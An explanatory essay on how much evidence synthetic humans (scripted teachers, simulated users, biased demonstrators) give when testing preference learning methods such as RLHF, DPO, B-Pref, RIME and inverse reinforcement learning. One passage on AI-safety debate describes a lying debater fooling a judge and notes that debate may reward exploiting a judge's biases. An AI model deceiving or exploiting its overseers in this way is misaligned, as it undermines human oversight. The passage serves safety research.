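# How much evidence synthetic humans provide when testing preference learning methods

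## Preference learning, synthetic humans and what a test can show

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their comparisons, ratings, demonstrations or conversation, and then acts on the result. Developers use it to make chatbots helpful and to teach robots tasks that are hard to write down as rules. Testing a new method requires someone whose preferences the system can learn, and very often a program fills that role. A synthetic human is any program that stands in for a person in such a test. It can be a few lines of code, a statistical model of human choices, or a language model instructed to play a user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, note that evaluations of personalised language models have relied mostly on invented users, simulated conversations and automated judges. The value of such a test depends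 on how the synthetic human works and on what the researchers conclude from the results.

### How a system learns from comparisons

The usual raw material is a pairwise comparison. A person looks at two answers from a chatbot, or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. A pick gives only an order, so the learner also needs a rule that connects picks to some underlying scale of value. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a numerical score, the reward, and supposes that a person prefers A to B with probability

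P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where exp(r) is the number 2.718 raised to the power r. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the person picks A with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. A gap of three points would raise that to 95%. Only the gap matters: rewards of 12 and 11 give 73% again. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. A chooser of this sort is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options win more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value times a constant (here the constant is one).

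Learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each answer or clip a number, and training adjusts the network until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people actually made. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this for Atari games and simulated robots, with clips one to two seconds long. Even this very simple method makes an assumption about human error. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better, the model includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% above to 71% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the gap in scores.

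In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, in the last step developers maximise the learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have drifted from their values at the start of this step.

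*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best possible solution to the penalised problem multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Every trained model therefore implies a reward for each answer, equal to β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, plus a term that is the same for all answers to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry depends only on the gaps between rewards, so the shared term cancels. With β at 1, a model that has become 7.39 times likelier to give answer A and 2.72 times likelier to give answer B implies the one-point gap of the earlier example. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons through this implied reward. DPO and training with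 a separate reward model both remain in use, and both assume a person who has a hidden score for everything and chooses between options by the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Why people make awkward test subjects

Human preference data is expensive and slow to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a language model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs around half a million dollars, and the data typically arrives over six weeks. A team also cannot simply reuse last year's comparisons, because the most useful ones involve answers from the model it is currently training.

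A laboratory with more money could solve those problems, but it still would not have people's true preferences to check its results against. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a latent reward generates people's choices, and they note that nobody has access to it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no amount of observation alone can reveal it. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which turns wants into actions, biases included. Suppose a man always orders tea, and an observer knows what he would order in every possible situation. He may love tea and choose well, loathe it and reliably choose the worst thing on the menu, or want nothing and order tea from habit. All three explanations predict the same orders in every situation.

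Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what a person wants. A program that describes the perverse tea-hater is about as short as one that describes the tea-lover, and blind habit is simpler than any realistic account of human biases. (This half of the argument is less formal than the rest, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.) The observer therefore has to make assumptions about which wants and which mistakes are plausible. People do this with each other all the time and often agree, so the result does not show that we can't understand each other. It is a serious problem for testing, though, because any "true reward" that a researcher ascribes to a real person already contains the researcher's assumptions, and these may be the same ones built into the method under test. Asking the person does not help much, because the answer is more behaviour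 to interpret.

A synthetic human removes this problem because the experimenter writes the scoring rule, called the ground-truth reward, and can check what the system learned against it. Christiano and colleagues note that they could score their agent when they knew the reward, but otherwise could only show videos and let a person judge.

### What the stand-ins are made of

The simplest synthetic human is a scripted agent, which applies a formula to the ground-truth reward. A scripted agent that labels behaviour is called a scripted teacher. Christiano and colleagues used one they called a synthetic oracle, which instantly and correctly picked whichever of two clips had earned more reward in the underlying task. Later scripted agents are programmed to make some errors.

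Other researchers fit a model to records of human behaviour, so the model's regularities, including the irrational ones, come from data. A recent example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on results from psychology experiments. They tested its predictions on participants and experiments held out of the training data. A fitted model may predict choices well, but any reward inside it is an estimate, which makes it a less reliable standard for checking what a preference learning method infers.

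Language models made more kinds of synthetic humans possible. A simulated annotator is a language model prompted to say which of several outputs a person would prefer, as in the AlpacaFarm toolkit of 2023. A user simulator writes the user's side of a conversation, either by playing a role or after fine-tuning on real users' messages. *PRISM-X* (2026) used both. The researchers gave GPT-4o a persona for each human participant, which was a description in the prompt that included demographics and the person's own account of their values. In one condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations with four chatbots and ranked them. In the other, it held the four conversations itself and then ranked them, which was harder and closer to what the participant had done.

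A digital twin is a persona that draws on one real person's own answers to predict that person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes putting someone's earlier survey responses, interview transcripts and other personal information into the prompt, then asking how that individual would respond. A twin may closely resemble the person, but what that person truly wants is still just as hard to observe.

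### A simulated user with a fixed profile

One current design is meant to combine natural conversation with a known set of preferences to check the results against. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that asks a user a few questions, turns the answers into a list of rules ("always serve drinks cold") and uses the rules to choose between actions for a household robot. The simulated user was Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. Its prompt contained a preference profile and the instruction that this was everything it knew about itself. It had to answer casually, in a sentence or two, without mentioning the profile. If a question went beyond the profile, it had to say it didn't mind either way and not invent a preference.

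The researchers created the profiles. One of the benchmarks is a set of kitchen tasks, and the people who had labelled it disagreed about what the robot should do, so the researchers replaced their labels with those of a single imaginary person who follows 57 rules. They say the test measures whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profiles resemble anyone's real preferences.

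They also ran a version with 30 people on 55 kitchen scenarios, of which 14 were of a familiar type and 41 changed the context or the objects. Both versions included two rival methods. GATE asks similar questions but works from the raw transcript, and CIPHER learns from corrections.

| Accuracy | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenarios, simulated user | 94.6% | 100.0% | 73.2–75.0% |
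| Familiar scenarios, 30 people | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Changed scenarios, simulated user | 97.6% | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Changed scenarios, 30 people | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

The comparison is imperfect because GATE could ask the simulated user up to fifteen questions, while the human participants answered at most five. Still, the simulation probably made the task easy for a good questioner. The simulated user's profile had seven dimensions, such as a preference for hot or cold drinks, and the scenarios depended on the same seven, so a questioner who asked about each one would learn everything there was to know about that user.

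### Four things a test can claim

Whether those differences matter depends on the claim. A mechanism claim is that a method can work, or can fail, when people behave in a stated way. CLIPR adopts a new rule only if accuracy on past decisions does not fall. To test this check, Hyk and Saisubramanian told the simulated user to contradict its profile and to keep changing its answers. Across three benchmarks, the system proposed 33 rule changes and 8 passed the check. This result is informative without real participants because the behaviour is stipulated. But the simulated user gave misleading answers only to questions, while the verdicts on past decisions still came from its true profile. A person who is confused about what they want would presumably be confused in both places, and the check would then have much less reliable information to use.

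A ranking claim is that one method beats another. In the table, CIPHER comes last in every comparison, with both simulated users and people. The order of GATE and CLIPR is less secure. On the familiar scenarios, GATE leads with the simulated user by less than one scenario out of fourteen, while CLIPR leads with people by about two. These margins are too small to conclude that the order reverses, and the different number of questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a researcher who had only the simulated results would have picked GATE over CLIPR.

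The simulated figures were too high throughout, which is a problem for claims about how well a method works or by how much it beats its rival. Every method in the table scored at least ten points lower with people, and GATE scored thirty points lower on the familiar scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a different task, extracting lasting facts about a user from past chats. Human annotators judged an additional 22% of the extracted facts problematic when the chats came from real users rather than synthetic datasets. A common error was to infer from a single translation request that the user "is learning French".

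An individual claim concerns what a particular person prefers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) points out that language-model judges agree well with people's ratings in aggregate, but their standard rubrics hide how much individuals' judgments differ. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested predictions of individual preferences with users of a personalised research assistant. Four language models received material about each user and worked examples, then predicted whether that user had liked or disliked a given output. They did no better than always guessing "liked", which requires no information about the user and was right two-thirds of the time because the researchers paired each disliked output with two liked ones.

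### The case for starting with people

Some researchers object to testing with synthetic humans first and real people later. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written at OpenAI, is an early statement of this view. They argue that methods for making AI systems do what people want depend on people giving good answers, and that whether people do so is an empirical question about human reasoning and bias. Safety research at the time relied largely on video games, robotics and toy grid worlds, where problems on the human side might never appear. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people play the machines' role as well as the human one.

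Their main example is debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Debate should bring out the truth if the judge is good, but it may reward whoever exploits the judge's biases if the judge is poor. Machine learning cannot settle which kind of judge people are. They tried debate informally with human experts as debaters, one of whom was lying. In one early trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had sat through the debate believed the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Someone programming a scripted judge would probably not have thought to include that mistake.

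Irving and Askell valued negative results highly, because learning early that a scheme fails leaves time to find another. Their main worry was that an experiment would pass a scheme that does not work. They also expected relative findings, such as which of two formats works better, to carry over to future systems better than absolute ones.

Language models can now argue in natural language, so the proposal no longer needs human debaters to stand in for them, but its point about the judge still holds. That point is also a problem for a popular compromise that Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate, in which researchers try many designs on simulated participants and test only the most promising ones on people. If the simulation lacks the human failing that matters, researchers will choose the wrong designs, and the later human study won't test the ones they dropped.

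The simplest objection to starting with people is the cost. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take millions to tens of millions of short human interactions, which would cost at least as many dollars at Lambert's lowest price. A harder objection is that the experimenter doesn't have the right answers to check the results against. Irving and Askell faced a version of this problem, because testing whether debate favours honesty requires the experimenter to know the right answer. Their solution was to pick questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, such as whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. That works for matters of fact, but not for the question of what the judge wants, because no experimenter knows the answer.

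## Scripted teachers that label with programmed errors

With a scripted teacher, the experimenter does know what the judge wants. Early scripted teachers, such as the synthetic oracle of Christiano and colleagues, had a different weakness, which was that they never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to fix this with a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and scoring rules on which researchers can compare methods. Its scripted teachers compare pairs of clips and make programmed errors. (Other researchers have programmed biases into demonstrations, which raises separate problems.)

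### How the teachers choose

Each question presents two short clips of a simulated robot. The ground-truth reward gives every time step of a clip a number, and the perfect teacher, called Oracle, picks the clip with the higher total. One program produces all the imperfect teachers as well, depending on how the experimenter sets five numbers. It works in this order:

1. If neither clip's total reaches a skip threshold, the teacher gives no answer and the pair drops out of the data. This represents a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
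2. If the two totals differ by less than an equal threshold, the teacher answers "equal".
3. Otherwise, the teacher picks clip A over clip B with probability exp(βV_A) / (exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B)), where V is a weighted total of a clip's rewards.
4. With probability ε, the program reverses the pick.

The weights in step 3 model short-sightedness. The last time step counts in full, the one before it counts γ times as much, the one before that γ² times as much, and so on. When γ is 1, every step counts equally, and lower values make the teacher give more weight to the end of the clip. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. When β is zero, the teacher picks at random, and as β grows, its probability of picking the better clip approaches 1.

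Suppose two clips of three steps each have rewards (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The perfect teacher picks the first because its total is 3 and the other's is 2. A short-sighted teacher with γ at 0.5 picks the second, because the 3 came two steps before the end and counts for only 0.75, while the 2 counts in full. If β is 1, the choice is partly random. The chance of picking the first clip is then 0.73 when every step counts equally, because the totals differ by one point, and it falls to 0.22 when γ is 0.5.

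A 10% mistake rate alone lowers 0.73 to 0.68 (0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1). This is harsher than the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, because random answers are still right half the time. Mistakes can also partly offset a teacher's bias. If the short-sighted teacher makes mistakes 10% of the time, its chance of picking the first clip rises from 0.22 to 0.28.

In their tests, Lee and colleagues gave each imperfect teacher only one flaw. The Stoc (stochastic) teacher has β = 1, the Myopic teacher has γ = 0.9, and the Mistake teacher has ε = 0.1. For the Skip and Equal teachers, the threshold is a tenth of the robot's current average reward per clip, so it rises as the robot improves.

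A γ of 0.9 would not change the answer in the three-step example (2.43 against 2). But in the walking tasks, where clips are 50 steps long, it puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps. The same β can also mean a careless teacher in one task and a nearly perfect one in another, because rewards in different tasks run on different scales. Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for this but kept β at 1.

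### Which algorithms coped with which errors

Lee and colleagues tested PrefPPO and PEBBLE, two leading algorithms of 2021, on four simulated tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and using a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. In PEBBLE, the robot explores before the teacher gives any labels, and the algorithm rescores all the robot's past experience whenever the estimated reward changes. The score was the success rate for the arm tasks and, for the walking tasks, the reward the robot earned as a fraction of what it earned when trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

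PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that can give plainly wrong labels. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes these results as showing that the two algorithms perform well only when the teacher makes no errors. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the reward model to be only 95% sure of any label, barely helped.

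Both algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational teacher, which Stoc is, so their model of the teacher had the right form. They still struggled with Stoc, probably because they had too few labels to average out the noise.

On the four-legged task, the Skip and Equal teachers produced better results than the perfect one. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later found the same order with PEBBLE, with average returns (total reward per episode) of 620 for the perfect teacher, 743 for Equal and 776 for Skip, although individual runs varied a lot. A likely explanation is that the perfect teacher picks a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and the learner treats that choice as evidence of a real difference. Labeling such clips as equal is more accurate. Skip and Equal, two of B-Pref's five flaws, are therefore arguably not errors.

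### What later researchers did with B-Pref

The perfect teacher remained the most common choice among researchers, according to Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. Their crowdsourced labels produced results that matched the perfect teacher's until the last round of feedback, then fell behind.

Cheng and colleagues focused on the Mistake teacher because it did the most damage, and they reasoned that a method that handles hard cases should adapt to easier ones. Their algorithm, RIME, builds on PEBBLE and tries to remove wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training the reward model usually gives wrong labels a low probability. RIME discards labels whose probability is below a moving cutoff, but if the probability is below one in a thousand,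 it reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.

Averaged over error rates of up to 30%, RIME's return on two-legged walking was 838, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, and its success rate at pressing the button was 86%, compared with 50%. The two tied on a running task. But with the number of labels held constant, RIME's success rate at pressing the button fell from 99.9% at a 10% error rate to 92% at 20% and 39% at 30%.

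Other researchers changed the teachers. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a Skip teacher that discards a random 10% of pairs, whereas B-Pref's Skip teacher discards pairs in which both clips are poor. Results reported "with the Skip teacher" may therefore come from teachers that behave quite differently.

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out to group users with similar tastes and train one robot controller per group. Their 30 scripted users rate single clips as good or bad. For each label, the program draws one of five B-Pref error types at random, and the errors change 16% of labels at the lower setting and 28% at the higher. Kim and colleagues say the errors make the scripted users "more closely resemble real humans", and that researchers often add such errors to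 make scripted tests more credible. They leave tests with real people to future work.

Lee and colleagues had been more careful, writing that each error by itself "may not exactly model real human behavior". They suggested combining errors to create more complex teachers. Kim and colleagues combined them, but they offer no evidence that the resulting teachers behave more like humans.

### The objection that nobody asked any humans

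Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, had already raised this problem. They call B-Pref a promising step, but object that none of its errors is based on research on cognitive biases and that it uses no human data. They argue that a model of human feedback must be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert and a novice can reliably judge different things, and a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn and tire as they go, whereas a B-Pref teacher has the same mistake rate on its first question and its two-thousandth.

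*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists further things that scripted feedback leaves out, including distraction, delay, disagreement between labellers and misunderstanding of the task. Someone who has misunderstood the task may answer quite consistently but according to a different reward, and no setting of B-Pref's five numbers produces that behaviour. Disagreement was common in one study the paper cites. Researchers agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of judgements in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task, and on a small subset they agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

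There is some data on when people make labeling errors. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and picked the one that better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. Their picks matched the ground-truth reward less often when the two clips' rewards were closer. The Stoc teacher errs in roughly this way. The Mistake teacher, which Cheng and colleagues built their algorithm around, is less like these people because it is as likely to err when one robot is sprinting and the other has fallen over as when the two look the same.

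The same finding casts doubt on some practical advice from B-Pref. On the four-legged task, Lee and colleagues found that asking about the pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain worked best. A perfect teacher answers those questions as well as any others, but people may find them the hardest because they are often close calls. The advice could therefore be less useful with real labellers.

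### When the errors depend on the clips

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests what happens when wrong labels are concentrated on certain kinds of pairs. It describes a teacher by a function that gives the probability of reversing the correct label on each pair of clips. The errors are uniform if that probability is the same for every pair, and feature-dependent if it varies with what is in the clips.

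Li and colleagues programmed several versions. Similarity errors fall on clips that resemble each other, judged either by raw distance or by distance between compressed summaries from a neural network. Magnitude errors fall on pairs that differ greatly in the force applied at the robot's joints, which can make a movement look unstable. Margin errors fall on the pairs where the reward model currently predicts the smallest gap, so they move as the model learns. Hybrid errors combine the margin rule with one of the others. The researchers then trained RIME with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. These are some of its average returns over five runs, where higher is better:

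| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair (uniform) | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Large difference in joint force (magnitude) | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Similar clips (raw distance) | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Reward model unsure (margin) | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
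| Similar clips and model unsure (hybrid) | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

Individual results are not very reliable. For instance, the uniform-error result for Quadruped at 10% has a standard deviation of 270. The overall count is more informative. Eight types of structured error and three tasks give 24 comparisons at each error rate, and structured errors led to a lower return than uniform ones in 20 of them at 10%, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. In three robot-arm tasks, structured errors were worse in all 15 comparisons at 10%.

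The comparison for one of the eight error types is slightly biased against RIME. For the hybrid of magnitude and margin errors, Li and colleagues tried several mixtures and reported the "optimum" for each task and error rate, presumably the most damaging one. Without that type, structured errors are still worse for RIME than uniform ones in 17 of 21 cases at the 10% rate. It seems safe to say that structured errors are often worse for RIME, but the result at 20% is close to an even split, and Walker is frequently an exception.

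RIME's filtering method shows why structured errors are harder to detect. If the reward model gives clip A a 99.95% chance of being the better one, a wrong label naming clip B has a probability of 0.05%, and RIME correctly reverses it. If the model gives clip A a 55% chance, the wrong label has a probability of 45%, and no sensible cutoff will separate it from the right one. RIME can catch a good share of uniform errors because they fall on both kinds of pair, but margin errors fall only on close pairs, where right and wrong labels have similar probabilities.

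An error that is hard to detect may still do little harm. If two clips earn nearly the same reward, preferring the wrong one misleads the robot only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest this is why errors based on raw distance were comparatively mild in some tasks. They also used the ground-truth reward to design errors that would evade RIME's filter, and on Walker these did less damage than uniform errors at every error rate. Magnitude errors were often mild too, and they think this is because the pattern is regular enough for RIME to pick up.

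Li and colleagues also tested a labeller whose errors were not programmed, using Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images. Its smallest version compared pictures of a cart balancing a pole and got 46% of the labels wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. Training on these labels still worked fairly well, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random (closer to zero is better). With a similar error rate, a robot arm failed to learn a harder task involving a football.

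This may help explain a result from Cheng and colleagues, who asked five students with no background in robotics to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' labels disagreed with an expert-written reward almost 40% of the time, four times the rate of B-Pref's Mistake teacher, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels. In Li and colleagues' simulations, 40% uniform errors left RIME with a return of only 120 on Walker. The tasks are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the students probably made most of their errors when the two behaviors were nearly equally good. Some may not have been errors, since the students knew only that the goal was a backflip and may have had their own idea of a good one.

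Research on language models has begun to treat errors similarly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a training method that estimates how likely each comparison's label is to be wrong. The method predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO on data with errors of this kind.

### How far a stress test gets

A defender of B-Pref can reply to Lindner and El-Assady that a stress test needs only plausible errors. If an algorithm fails when one label in ten is wrong, its developers should know, even if people don't make exactly those mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues partly agree. They think scripted feedback should be a core part of any evaluation, because it is cheap and allows fair comparisons, but that it is not enough by itself. Cheng and colleagues go slightly further and say that doing well with several scripted teachers suggests a method will do well with people, though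 they also call for error models closer to human behaviour.

The reply is a much stronger defense of failures as evidence than of successes. PEBBLE's failure with the Mistake teacher reveals a weakness that could matter with people. RIME passed the same test, but that shows only that it can cope with one arrangement of errors. When Li and colleagues changed only where the errors fell, its return on Cheetah dropped from 473 to 182, and there are always other plausible errors to try. Even failures need careful interpretation, because the students and the image-reading model both had error rates that would look hopeless if their errors were uniform.

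Scripted tests can therefore support claims about how a method works, provided the claims name the error. "RIME's filter misses wrong labels on close pairs" is a sound conclusion from a scripted test, even if no human ever mislabels pairs that way.

Claims about how algorithms rank are much less reliable. On Cheetah with 40% uniform errors, RIME earned 309 and PEBBLE 234. When the same share of errors fell on similar clips that the reward model was unsure about, PEBBLE earned 280 and RIME earned 0.04. Li and colleagues conclude that an algorithm without a filter can beat RIME in most settings, though they compared RIME with three such algorithms each time, and any one of them could beat it. On Quadruped with 10% errors, RIME had the highest average of the four algorithms under every type of error they compared. A ranking that holds under every type of error tried so far, as PEBBLE's lead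 over PrefPPO mostly did in B-Pref, deserves more weight than one that holds only for uniform errors. If the ranking changes with the type of error, choosing between two algorithms requires knowing how people's errors are distributed, which the scripted teacher was supposed to make unnecessary.

These teachers can't support claims about the size of an effect. At the same 30% error rate, RIME's return on Walker ranges from 363 to 625 in the table above, depending only on where the errors fall. Claims about individual people hardly arise, since every B-Pref teacher's preferences follow the task's built-in reward. Kim and colleagues' 30 scripted users do have different preferences, but each user's preferences are three weights that the researchers' program generated.

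## Biased demonstrators and the cost of a wrong model of the human

A person can also teach a robot by showing it what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour is inferred from recordings of them, for example, driving a car or playing a game. This requires a model of how people act on their preferences, and most methods assume that the demonstrator is either optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If people behave differently, the model is misspecified. Demonstrators have to predict what each action will do and weigh later rewards against earlier ones, so they can make more kinds of mistakes than people picking the better of two clips. These mistakes also tend to repeat. A driver who overestimates the car's grip does so at every corner, so more data won't average the error out.

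### Building a bias into a planner

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, set out to measure how much such biases matter. They could not give people one bias at a time, and they had no access to anyone's true reward, so they simulated the demonstrators. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how a rational agent values each situation, or state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

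For each action a, the agent considers every state s′ that might follow. It multiplies the value V of s′ by a discount γ slightly below 1 and adds the immediate reward r. It then averages these sums over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities P, and takes the action with the highest average. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a program starts with a guess for V and reapplies the equation until the values stop changing.

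Each simulated bias alters one part of this equation. Short-sightedness lowers γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 4 that is ten steps away is worth 3.62 now, and the agent will walk past a reward of 1 to get it. With γ at 0.8 the distant reward is worth only 0.43, so the agent takes the nearby one. (In B-Pref, a low γ made a judge neglect the start of a clip. Here it makes a planner neglect the future.)

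Under the illusion of control, the agent raises each probability in P to the power n and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a step on ice goes the intended way 80% of the time and sideways 20%. The agent believes the step will go the intended way 94% of the time if n is 2, but only 53% if n is 0.1.

The other biases work similarly. Noise replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards better actions. Optimism inflates the probability of good outcomes, and loss aversion gives losses more weight than gains.

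### Why a biased driver can be easier to read

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards, each with four possible levels, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner used up to 30 steps of behaviour, along with the exact type and strength of the demonstrator's bias, to update its probabilities for the 64 candidates by Bayes' rule.

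With enough data, the learner did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. The comparison slightly favors the biases, because the researchers tried several strengths of each and compared the best one with the rational agent. The best strengths were also not always realistic. For the illusion of control, the best was n = 0.1, which describes someone who thinks they have almost no control, the reverse of the bias psychologists report.

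A rational agent often does the same thing whatever its exact preferences. Given a choice between nothing and an item worth 1, it takes the item, and it does the same if the item is worth 3. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the item 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the frequency of its mistakes reveals how much it wants the item.

Their driving example shows the same effect with short-sightedness. A simulated driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping up speed. The learner has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if the weight is low, but leaves the road to overtake the front car if it is high.

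The researchers measured log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true weight. Before the learner saw any driving, the four weights were equally likely and the log loss was 1.386. It was still 1.383 after the learner watched the seven-step driver, so the learner had learned almost nothing. With the three-step driver it fell to 0.690, about the value expected if two weights led to overtaking and two to merging. With the five-step driver it was 0.824, which matches a split of one weight against three.

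### When the learner mistakes a bias for noise

These gains depend on the learner having the right model of the demonstrator. Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. It often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial probabilities. The learner's model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had.

A wrong model of the human does damage by making the learner confident in the wrong answer. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon. A learner that assumes the agent's only mistakes are random infers that the far reward can't be much better than the near one, and more demonstrations of the same walk make it more certain.

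However, even an approximate model of the bias can help. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noise. Modeling a demonstrator as steeply discounting the future also helped when the demonstrator actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. These results suggest that simulated biases could be useful approximations of real ones, provided we know roughly which bias a person has.

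### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a learner could do without knowing a person's biases in advance. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that instead assumes the student prefers immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

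Their alternative is to train a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, then search for the reward that would make this network produce the observed behaviour. They tried two versions. The first learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second had no known rewards, but started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. They used 12 simulated demonstrators in grid worlds for the test: an optimal one, five biased ones and a noisy copy of each. The scores below are averages of their results, as a percentage of the best possible reward.

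| Learner | Six noiseless demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour, exact planner | 96% | 48% |
| Assumes optimal behaviour, neural network | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour, neural network | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns the bias, starting from optimal planning | 87% | 86% |
| Learns the bias with no such start | 3% | 3% |

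Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98% and the networks about 87%. For the noisy demonstrators, however, an exact planner with the wrong assumption about noise does much worse than a network that has learned the bias. Real people are noisy, so learning the bias looks more promising than they suggest.

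The neural network's weakness may also have been temporary. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. On the same benchmark, they came close to the maximum score with every type of demonstrator. In another test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards a goal, without picking anything up. The network inferred a reward from these gestures, and a robot trained on that reward carried an object most of the way to the goal. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is the goal, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward.

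But this method needs a large set of behaviour labelled with the correct rewards, and its guarantee holds only if later demonstrators behave like those in the training data. A simulation can supply any number of these labels, but if the training demonstrators are scripts, the guarantee covers only people who behave like the scripts.

### Biases that affect one kind of feedback and not another

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that any bias in how people predict the effects of their actions distorts demonstrations but not comparisons, because the outcomes being compared have already happened. For example, someone who misjudges how slippery the ice is will steer badly, but may still be able to tell which of two finished runs went better. The researchers reached this conclusion by reasoning, not by experiment. The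 bias they simulated in comparisons was short-sightedness, which distorts both demonstrations and comparisons.

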